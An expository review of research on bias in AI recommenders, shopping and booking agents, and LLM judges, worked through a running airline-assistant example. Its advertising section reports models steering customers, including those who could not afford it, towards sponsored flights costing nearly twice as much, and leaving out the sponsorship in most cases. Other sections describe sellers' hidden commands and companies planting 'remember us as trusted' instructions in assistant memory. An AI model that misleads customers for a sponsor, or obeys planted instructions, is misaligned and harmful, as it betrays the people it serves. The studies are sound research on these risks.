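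Accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points when a weaker option was moved to the first or last place, and by at most 6.5 points when its description was padded. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered every model's accuracy in hiring by 9 to 29 points but had no consistent effect in the other tasks. Small changes are weak evidence, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in hiring ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% across the tests before the researchers added any cue.

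Some of these cues are also evidence of quality. A large following among programmers is some evidence that a paper is useful, and a degree from a famous university bears directly on education, one of the three hiring criteria. A model that accepts a false claim to a degree makes a factual error, which the employer could prevent by checking applicants' claims.

### Why the options have to be close

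A test would not detect a cue's influence if the best option were far better than its rivals, because the model would choose it despite the cue. Tang and colleagues showed this with GPT-4o in a hiring task. When the rivals met two of the three criteria, an endorsement lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%, and a command lowered it to 61.5%. When the rivals met only one criterion, accuracy was at least 98% with every cue.

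The benchmark therefore measures how easily a cue changes the model's choice between options of similar quality, and it may overstate how often models err in everyday use. If one list in five were that close and the others had a clear winner, a loss of 11.5 points on the close lists would be about 2.3 points overall. The person also loses less by getting the second-best option when it is nearly as good as the best.

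A model may often have to choose among options of similar quality, because a search has usually removed the poor ones first. Six flights to Lisbon, for example, might differ by only an hour and a few euros. If a cue unrelated to quality decides such cases, it does little harm to each passenger but could shift many bookings from one airline to another.

### What a label is worth

Counting how often a cue wins can hide how strong it is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured strength in money. They showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a cue to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The cue's *price-equivalent* is the smallest premium *g* at which the product's share of choices, *S(g)*, falls to one half:

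PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

At equal prices, the model chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six cues, so the cues looked equally strong. But their price-equivalents, the price premiums that would cancel their advantage, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 against a $100 rival.

One of the largest premiums came from wording alone. One product's description included "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences state the same fact, whereas an expert's endorsement might be informative, so the wording result fits the definition of bias better than the endorsement result does. Most of the models were old by late 2026, but Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, the decision model. Most cues did not sway it, but the strongest claims of popularity did.

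Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied labels in a simulated online shop. The page showed eight products in two rows, and the researchers randomly varied their order, labels, prices and ratings. They fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product *j* has a score *Uⱼ* and the agent buys it with probability

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

A label that adds *β* to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(*β*). For GPT-4.1, an "Overall Pick" badge added 0.802, which multiplies the odds by 2.23. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and the badge changes them to 2.23 to 9, or 19.9%. The same calculation gives these chances for a product that starts at 10%:

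| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

Trusting the badge is reasonable if the shop awards it on merit, but the shop could instead sell it. The models sometimes missed small but real advantages. When otherwise identical products differed by 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the best-rated one in 28.7% of trials.

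### Order and early offers

All three models preferred products in the top row but differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the left, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right. If Claude bought a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it bought the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

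Position had a much larger effect in Allouah and colleagues' study than in BiasRecBench, probably because their request was less specific. They asked only for something that would suit a typical person, while BiasRecBench states requirements that one option meets best.

Newer evidence suggests that reasoning reduces the effect of position. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared how five models behaved over 7,000 shopping sessions with data on human shoppers. The models inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank deterred them less. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Some models also penalized middle listings when choosing, and more reasoning effort reduced that penalty in all of them.

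Reasoning does not remove every bias. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models that operated software through its screens. The models remained highly susceptible to nudges, and reasoning changed which nudges worked. Reasoning helped agents override a default option mainly in the flagship models.

Agents that deal with sellers are also sensitive to the order in which offers arrive. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' AI assistants ask restaurants or building contractors for offers. The assistants accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. A business's place in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices. A restaurant dealing with such assistants could gain more by replying faster than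 by lowering its prices.

More choice also led to worse purchases. Bansal and colleagues calculated the customer's benefit as

benefit = value × fit − price

where *fit* is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that contacting unsuitable businesses brings in poor early offers, which the assistants then accept. A developer could make an assistant wait for several offers before it compares them, at the cost of a slower purchase.

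### Sellers who write for models

Sellers can adapt their listings to these preferences. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model a product's features and sales figures and asked it to improve the description without inventing anything. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. Wang found that models respond similarly to sales language in tool descriptions.

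Dishonest listings swayed some models. In the Magentic market, businesses claimed false awards, invented customer numbers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models paid more to the dishonest businesses, and businesses that used hidden commands often received all of these models' payments.

If many sellers manipulate their pages, they may all lose recommendations. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work on live search assistants, in which manipulated pages promoted one seller's product and discredited its competitors. As the number of these pages grew, the assistants recommended every product less often.

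### Advertising inside assistants

The company that runs an assistant may also want to influence its recommendations. OpenAI has started to show advertisements in ChatGPT, and travel sites earn commissions on some bookings. Wu and colleagues tested this conflict of interest with 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The developer's instructions suggested but did not require that the model favour certain airlines. The customer could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

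Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. For many models, it depended on whether the customer seemed rich or poor. Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored flight 21.4% of the time on average. The models were following a suggestion from the operator, so these figures measure whose interests they put first and are weak evidence of how well they can compare flights.

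This explains an apparent conflict with the shopping tests, where a "Sponsored" label made a sale slightly less likely. That label was part of a listing, and the model could treat it as a reason for doubt. In the flight test, the sponsorship came with the operator's instructions.

Customers would often not have known about the sponsorship. In another test, customers asked for a specific airline that was not a sponsor, and the models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway. When they did, they left out the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and the price in 21%. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves.

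An advertiser can also influence what a person does next without making the answer less accurate. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of sponsored follow-up questions, which the search company Perplexity offered and has reportedly phased out. The airline's assistant could describe all six flights fairly and then suggest the follow-up "Book the 14:30 now?"

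People often follow a chatbot's sales pitch. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a selection where one in five was sponsored. They picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search page and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. More than half still picked one when they were warned that the chatbot would promote certain books.

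It is less clear that this harmed them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that the persuaded participants were not significantly less likely to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. But someone may value a book at more than a dollar and still have preferred another one.

### Preferences planted in memory

Some companies have tried to influence assistants through the notes that assistants save about their users. Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 such attempts by 31 companies over 60 days, in links in email traffic. The links were presented as a way to summarise a page, but they also included instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

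Microsoft counted attempts but did not say how many succeeded. The attempts' effects varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviours previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer occurred.

A stored preference can strongly affect which sources current models cite. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested this with remembered preferences for certain news outlets. Across three kinds of preference, its measure of citations to the preferred outlets rose by 42 to 54 points for GPT-6 Astra and by 12 to 22 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The smallest increase for Opus was within the margin of error. Users often want a model to follow their remembered preferences, but the model may not be able to tell a preference planted by a company from one that came from the user. Most assistants let people view and delete stored preferences, but a user who doesn't suspect anything has little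 reason to look.

### Remedies

Warnings helped GPT-4o resist bias in BiasRecBench. Tang and colleagues told the model to guard against bias and put quality first, then repeated nine of the most harmful tests. Accuracy fell by at most 8.5 points with the warning, compared with 6.0 to 20.5 points without it. Claimed popularity in shopping remained the most harmful cue. A warning may not work as well on other models, since a similar instruction in Wang's experiments on tool choice changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

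Further training had mixed results. Tang and colleagues trained two models with 14 billion parameters on 50 hiring cases that explained why the best candidate was best. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.0% when false endorsements were present, but it rose almost as much without them, from 71.3% to 78.0%, which suggests that the model had mainly become better at choosing candidates in general.

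Position effects are harder to remove with instructions. Allouah and colleagues told their agents to ignore position, which made little difference. When they also told the agents to prioritise price, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained. The bias persisted even though the standard prompt already asked each agent to explain its main criteria, and how every product performed on them, before choosing.

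Shuffling the list is fairer to sellers, because each gets a turn in the best position, but it doesn't improve any single choice. A model that always picks the first of two flights will pick the better one only half the time after a shuffle. Buecheler and colleagues note that such a model can also look indifferent between the flights in a test that averages over both orders.

In Wang's tests, removing promotional text helped small models choose tools that could do the job. The airline can easily do this for its own flights by giving the model only times, prices and connections. But a shopping agent that reads other companies' pages would have to separate sales language from facts, and false product claims can look like facts.

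None of this helps a customer when the operator has told the assistant to favour sponsors. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended them more than 90% of the time. Customers may have more success by adding their own requests. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test with four such prompts, including a request for a table. The most effective prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

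## Do recommendations treat people and suppliers unequally?

Suppose two passengers ask the airline's assistant to suggest a hotel in Lisbon, with the same dates, budget and preferences. The assistant treats users unequally if one passenger gets worse suggestions because of her name, and it treats suppliers unequally if it never suggests a good new guesthouse to anyone. These problems need separate tests, because an assistant could give every passenger the same list and still leave the guesthouse out.

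### Changing one personal detail

To detect unequal treatment of users, researchers run a *paired test*. They send a model the same request twice and change only one personal attribute, usually through a cue such as a first name. If the model suggests a salary, the average gap between men and women over *n* pairs is

G = (1/n) Σ (Mᵢ − Fᵢ)

Here *Mᵢ* and *Fᵢ* are the salaries for the male and female versions of request *i*. Salaries of $81,000 and $80,000 give a gap of $1,000, or 1.25% of the female figure. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a good test uses many pairs and also measures how much the answers vary when a prompt is repeated.

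FaiRLLM, an early fairness benchmark from 2023, compared the music and films a model recommended without any personal details with those it recommended when the prompt stated the user's group. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026) ran similar comparisons on Gemini and found that religion, country and continent were among the attributes with the largest disparities for both music and films.

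A different list isn't always worse, though. A difference is easiest to justify when it follows from needs the user has stated, and harder to justify when the model guesses a preference from the user's group. For example, a passenger who says they use a wheelchair should get hotels with step-free access.

Recommendations that change with the user's dialect are a borderline case of unequal treatment. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave models the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for 20 recommendations. Llama 3.1 70B picked an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English than when it was in Southern American English, and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. In a separate shopping test, mixing Hindi and English also led it to recommend more clothing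 and exercise goods and fewer beauty products. The larger gpt-oss model showed no significant difference for restaurants. Some people who mix Hindi and English may want Indian food, but someone who asks "Where's a good place to eat?" hasn't requested it, and the model could ask which cuisine they prefer.

### Pay and career advice

Pay advice shows clearer gaps between men and women. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 requests for job-negotiation advice to four models, using names and pronouns to signal the candidate's sex. All four recommended higher target salaries for men than for equally qualified women. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

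The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher priority for men. These differences closely matched 500 American adults' ratings of which terms they associated with caregivers and which with breadwinners.

Born and colleagues argue that even if women value flexibility more on average, assuming this of candidates who had said nothing about their families or preferences is statistical discrimination. Such a preference is also a weaker defence for different salary targets, because a candidate who wants flexible hours can still ask for full pay. A woman who receives this advice can't easily discover the gap, since she doesn't see what the model would have told a man.

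Hiding a woman's name on her résumé might not be enough to prevent unequal treatment. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They had five models estimate salaries, prompted to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

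The male and female versions differed in wording as well as names. For instance, a man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés to separate the effect of the names from that of the wording. The table shows how much each raised the ordinary recruiter's salary estimate.

| Model | Male name and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
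| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

Wording affected pay in all four models, even when the name stayed the same. Some of that effect may be legitimate, because phrases such as "business leader" can describe relevant experience.

In the same study, GPT-4o-mini's top five job suggestions often differed between the male and female versions of a résumé. In a check on eight résumés, the male and female lists overlapped by 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two answers to an identical prompt overlapped by 0.517. Most of the difference between the male and female lists could therefore be ordinary variation. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that changing one protected attribute often alters a ranked list substantially, but this is evidence of bias only to the extent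 that the change exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

### Tests that find little or no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear demographic gap in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

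The null result is strongest for hiring, where the data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in an earlier study of charitable aid. They don't rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) also found little evidence of unequal treatment. Only four of its 34 results remained statistically significant after correction. Names associated with white men scored lowest in all four, but according to the paper, this pattern might not replicate. The two null results are not fully independent, because Vohra and Ravikiran used applicant profiles from *AgentFairBench*.

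The null results and the salary gaps may both be right. A model that values a man's work at $81,000 and a woman's at $80,000 could easily rate both 4 out of 5. The question put to a model can also affect which group it favours. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured Black and female candidates for interviews by up to 12 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to show that different cues for the same group can change both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

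### Suppliers with few reviews

A supplier can be at a disadvantage because few people have chosen it before. *Popularity bias* is a tendency to recommend popular items more than users' own choices would warrant. One measure is the popularity gap for each user:

gap = average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items the user chose

An item's popularity is the number of past interactions with it, such as purchases or ratings. If the hotels a traveller chose average 200 past bookings and the recommended ones average 500, the popularity gap is 300 bookings.

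*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested how details on doctors' profiles affect recommendations. Having 400 reviews instead of 12 raised a doctor's chance of being recommended by 8.4 percentage points, and a rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised it by 31.4 points. Profiles of Hispanic women had a 5.7-point advantage over those of white men, although ethnicity and sex are not evidence of a doctor's competence. Some preference for doctors with more reviews is reasonable, because an average based on 400 reviews is more reliable than one based on 12. But it puts new doctors at a disadvantage, since they need patients to get reviews.

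### When recommendations become training data

A recommendation can also influence later recommendations. If the assistant sends travellers to popular hotels, those hotels gain bookings, and a system trained on the new bookings is more likely to recommend them again.

Language models can add to this loop before the ranking step. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) reviewed 116 studies and tested three common uses of these models: guessing which new items users would like and adding those guesses to the training data as if they were real choices, writing profiles of users and items, and recommending items directly.

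The researchers simulated a feedback loop with film ratings from MovieLens-1M, book reviews from Amazon and business reviews from Yelp:

1. They trained each system on earlier activity and divided the later activity into five periods.
2. In each period, the system recommended as many items as each active user had really consumed.
3. The simulation recorded all the recommendations as the user's choices.
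4. The system trained again on the enlarged record.

In the profiles, GPT-4o guessed the wrong occupation for 93% of MovieLens users and the wrong gender for 25%. It labelled many users "film critic", which wasn't among the dataset's occupations. In 4.1% to 13.1% of cases, the direct recommender, built on the small model OPT-6.7B, suggested items that did not exist.

Generated profiles and invented choices both increased popularity bias on all three datasets. The direct recommender left it unchanged or slightly reduced it. Park and colleagues suggest that the items it invented made the lists look more varied. If so, the lower bias doesn't benefit real suppliers.

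The loop also made the direct recommender depend on its own earlier output. For 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history that the model attended to most was one it had recommended. This may be partly because the recommended items were also the newest. On MovieLens, the system's *recall*, the share of relevant items it finds, fell by up to 6.2% over the five periods.

This was a stress test, because real people ignore many recommendations. When real choices replaced half of the simulated ones, the share of users for whom the model focused on its own suggestions fell to 45–65%, and recall rose by 23.7%. Popularity bias and invented content generally weakened but did not disappear. The airline therefore has reason to record whether a passenger found a hotel through the assistant or independently, and to keep the assistant's guesses separate from real bookings.

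### Accuracy scores from a leaked test

A developer deciding whether to use a fairer recommender needs to know how much accuracy it loses. Public benchmarks can misstate this loss if the language model saw the test data during training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, measured this effect by deliberately leaking data to Vicuna-7B, an open model, and then building recommenders on it.

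The table shows three methods' AUROC scores on MovieLens-1M for telling items a user liked from ones they didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The leaked tenth of the benchmark included some of its test data.

| Method | No leak | A tenth of the benchmark leaked | Only data from other sources added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| BinLLM | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

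The leak moved TALLRec from last place to first, so a developer could choose the wrong method and overestimate how well it works. Most of the gain came from memorising what past users liked, which is of little use for new customers. BinLLM's score rose by 29.3% on test items from the leaked data but by only 2.6% on the rest.

The experiment shows what leakage can do but does not measure how much it has inflated published scores. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models remember parts of MovieLens-1M, which is also one of the datasets in *EchoTrace*. Testing on new, private interactions would avoid the problem, but other researchers could not easily check the result.

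### What remedies give up

The airline could easily remove names and pronouns before a request reaches the recommender, but wording and dialect can still reveal a user's group. Removing those cues too could delete a résumé's relevant experience or a preference the user wanted the model to consider. An operator that keeps no record of sex or ethnicity also can't easily check whether its real users get unequal results.

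Instructions are another option, but their effects vary. One role in the résumé test was a senior expert with fairness training. When the models considered the whole profile, this role significantly narrowed the gender gap in only one of the five models.

More elaborate prompting may not help either. FACTER, a method from 2025, counts a violation when a recommendation's score for inaccuracy and unequal treatment exceeds a threshold. It then adds rules to the prompt, such as avoiding romance films for women. After each violation, it also raises the threshold:

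new threshold = 0.95 × old threshold + 0.05 × violation score

If the threshold is 1.0 and the score is 1.4, the threshold rises to 1.02. Violations can therefore fall partly because the test has become easier. In *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three small open models. Violations fell consistently, but the improvement did not reliably appear with a fixed threshold or in overall measures of fairness. When the models ranked a fixed list of films, a simple fairness instruction worked about as well as FACTER.

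To help new suppliers, an operator can rerank the list to give them more exposure. Suppose an assistant recommends five hotels that would each satisfy 80% of guests, and the operator replaces one with a new guesthouse that would satisfy 70%. If guests choose evenly among the five, average satisfaction falls from 80% to 78%, but the guesthouse gets bookings and reviews that show how good it is. The loss falls on the guests who try it, and is harder to justify if the assistant shows only one option.

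External auditors can compare answers that no single user would see side by side, but they have to design the test carefully. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. The models also ranked applications equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not informative about race. When asked what the request was for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. They also planted known disparities to check their method, which reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest.

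Even a careful audit covers only the questions, formats and model versions it tests. If the airline passed an audit of its hotel rankings and then changed models or started giving passengers a single recommendation, it would need another audit.

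## How far can a model's verdict on others' answers be trusted?

Checking answers by hand is slow, so developers often have a language model grade them. These judges rank models on leaderboards, score answers during training, and decide whether a draft such as the airline's refund reply needs another revision. Researchers also use them, sometimes with poor results. For example, the judge in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study of assistants with memory was error-prone.

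The practice spread after 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for comparing chatbots. According to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), they found that strong model judges agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that model judges favoured some answers because of their position in the prompt or their length.

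Researchers test judges mainly by swapping the order of the two answers, repeating the same prompt, adding a cue that should not matter, and comparing the verdicts with ground truth or human ratings. A judge can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent when the prompt is repeated, but its verdicts don't depend on the quality of the answers.

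### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest comparison with human ratings is the share of cases in which the judge and the person agree. This can look high just because one verdict is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

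Suppose the airline's staff grade 100 draft replies and find 90 good and 10 bad. The judge passes 88 of the good drafts and 8 of the bad ones, so it agrees with the staff on 90 drafts. But the staff pass 90% of drafts and the judge passes 96%, so by chance both would pass a draft 86.4% of the time and both would reject it 0.4% of the time. Chance agreement *pₑ* is therefore 0.868, observed agreement *pₒ* is 0.90, and kappa is only 0.24. The airline wanted the judge to catch bad drafts, but it misses eight of the ten.

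### Consistent judges with a position bias

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. It used 2,391 human comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 items from JudgeBench with objectively correct answers, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only a small part of it. If chance agreement is one in three, as they assume, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, which they exclude from the agreement figure but apparently include in kappa.

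Judges' rankings also depend on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks. JudgeBench separated strong judges from weak ones much better than MT-Bench did, with kappas ranging from 0.27 to 0.88.

The researchers measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Yet Qwen was also the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, with a repeat reliability of 0.992 out of 1, so a developer who tested it only by repeating the prompts would have missed its position bias.

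Norman and colleagues wrote down seven predictions before they tested the newest models:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement on MT-Bench still far exceeds kappa for the newest judges | Confirmed |
| Three models designed to reason have a position bias below 0.05 | True of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not of GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek V3.2 |
| At least one judge moves three or more places between benchmarks | Confirmed |
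| Kappas on MT-Bench span no more than 0.05 | They spanned 0.135, or about 0.065 among the top ten |
| Kappas on RewardBench are no higher than 0.05 | Refuted, with kappas from 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Swapping answers changes at least 1.5 times as many verdicts on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench | Confirmed for 7 of 16 judges |
| At least one judge has a repeat reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10 | Confirmed for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash |

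The second prediction did not get a fair test, because the researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning. They count the fourth as partly confirmed, although even the top ten exceeded the limit. The fifth assumed that RewardBench would always list the right answer first, which would have made kappa useless, but the researchers randomised the order. For the sixth, their detailed results show the increase in 10 of 17 judges, which is more than their summary reports.

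### Twelve tests on newer judges

Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allow for this with a measure called the *excess*:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

For example, Qwen3.8-27B changed about 15% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places and about 9% when it received the same prompt again, an excess of about 6 points. This measure can slightly understate a bias, because a random change sometimes cancels a change caused by the cue.

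Lukassen and colleagues tested seven language-model judges and eight decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, using tests based on CALM, a 2025 benchmark of judge biases. Some questions came from mathematics and science, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. The others were varied user requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts.

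| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five language models from 2026 | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
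| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Answers in the opposite order | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Broken reasoning in the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| Note about what one assistant likes to eat | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
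| Note naming a social group, such as "Female" | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
| Note saying "Software engineer" | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |

In the row on broken reasoning, unlike the others, a good judge should change its verdict, because the damage makes the originally better answer worse. The figures in that row measure how often judges failed to do so.

Position bias has almost vanished from the 2026 language models, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o strongly favoured the first answer. All eight decision models still have a position bias, but its direction varies, with five favouring the second answer. These biases appeared even though every judge was instructed in the prompt to ignore the order of the answers.

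However, the newer language models are not less biased overall. The excess averaged over the twelve tests was 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median 2026 model. The newer models are less sensitive to position but more sensitive to padding and citations.

### Which way the cues push

The 2026 language models were less likely to choose an answer if it had an emotional tone, a citation or padding. When the better answer had an emotional tone, their median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. An angry tone reduced accuracy the most and a cheerful one the least. Padding the better answer lowered accuracy from 97% to 85%. At the median, the decision models showed the same biases, though the one against padding was weaker. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead favoured answers with padding or citations.

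A judge model that penalizes a cue can appear more or less accurate depending on which answer contains it. Adding a citation to the worse answer raised the 2026 models' median accuracy from 67% to 89%, because they counted the citation against it. Adding one to the better answer lowered median accuracy to 31%. A benchmark that adds citations only to worse answers would therefore overstate these judges' accuracy.

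Claims of popularity and famous names can bias verdicts towards the answer they support. Five of the eight decision models showed a clear bias when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, while none of the 2026 language models did. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, but their excesses were 26 and 27, compared with 6 for Qwen. Turning a language model into a decision model can apparently add a bias, although the experiment can't show which part of the change is responsible.

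It is less clear that a judge is wrong to mark answers down for an emotional tone or added citations. GPT-4-Turbo may have made the answers less clear when it rewrote them in an emotional tone, and clarity was the main difference between the better and worse answers in that test. An angry explanation of a mathematics problem is also odder than a sympathetic reply to a stranded passenger. The citations were all invented, and a judge could reasonably distrust an answer that included one of the absurd ones, such as a quotation in which Nelson Mandela discusses a bird leaving its nest. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle the matter. The airline should therefore test whether its judge marks down drafts that cite a genuine fare rule.

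Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the judge's verdict, which seems to contradict the padding result. But they compared different answers, and a longer answer may contain more useful information. Lukassen and colleagues tested padding more directly by adding redundant text to the same answer. The two studies also used different judges.

### When decision models are good enough

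Decision models cost about 37 times less than the 2026 language models at the median and respond about six times faster. They were about as accurate on unaltered prompts, and six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on user requests. They can't explain a verdict, but a low probability can indicate that it needs a second opinion. In most tests, cues changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9.

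This warning fails for the most damaging cues. Giving the better answer an emotional tone changed about half of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability above 0.9, and adding a citation to it changed 14%. None of these tests covered scores for a single draft, such as the airline's.

### Earlier scores

A draft that fails its first check often goes back for revision, and the second judge may see the first score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the earlier score affects the new verdict. *Anchoring* is the tendency to move an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described each text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark.

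Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22.3 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14.4 percentage points, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

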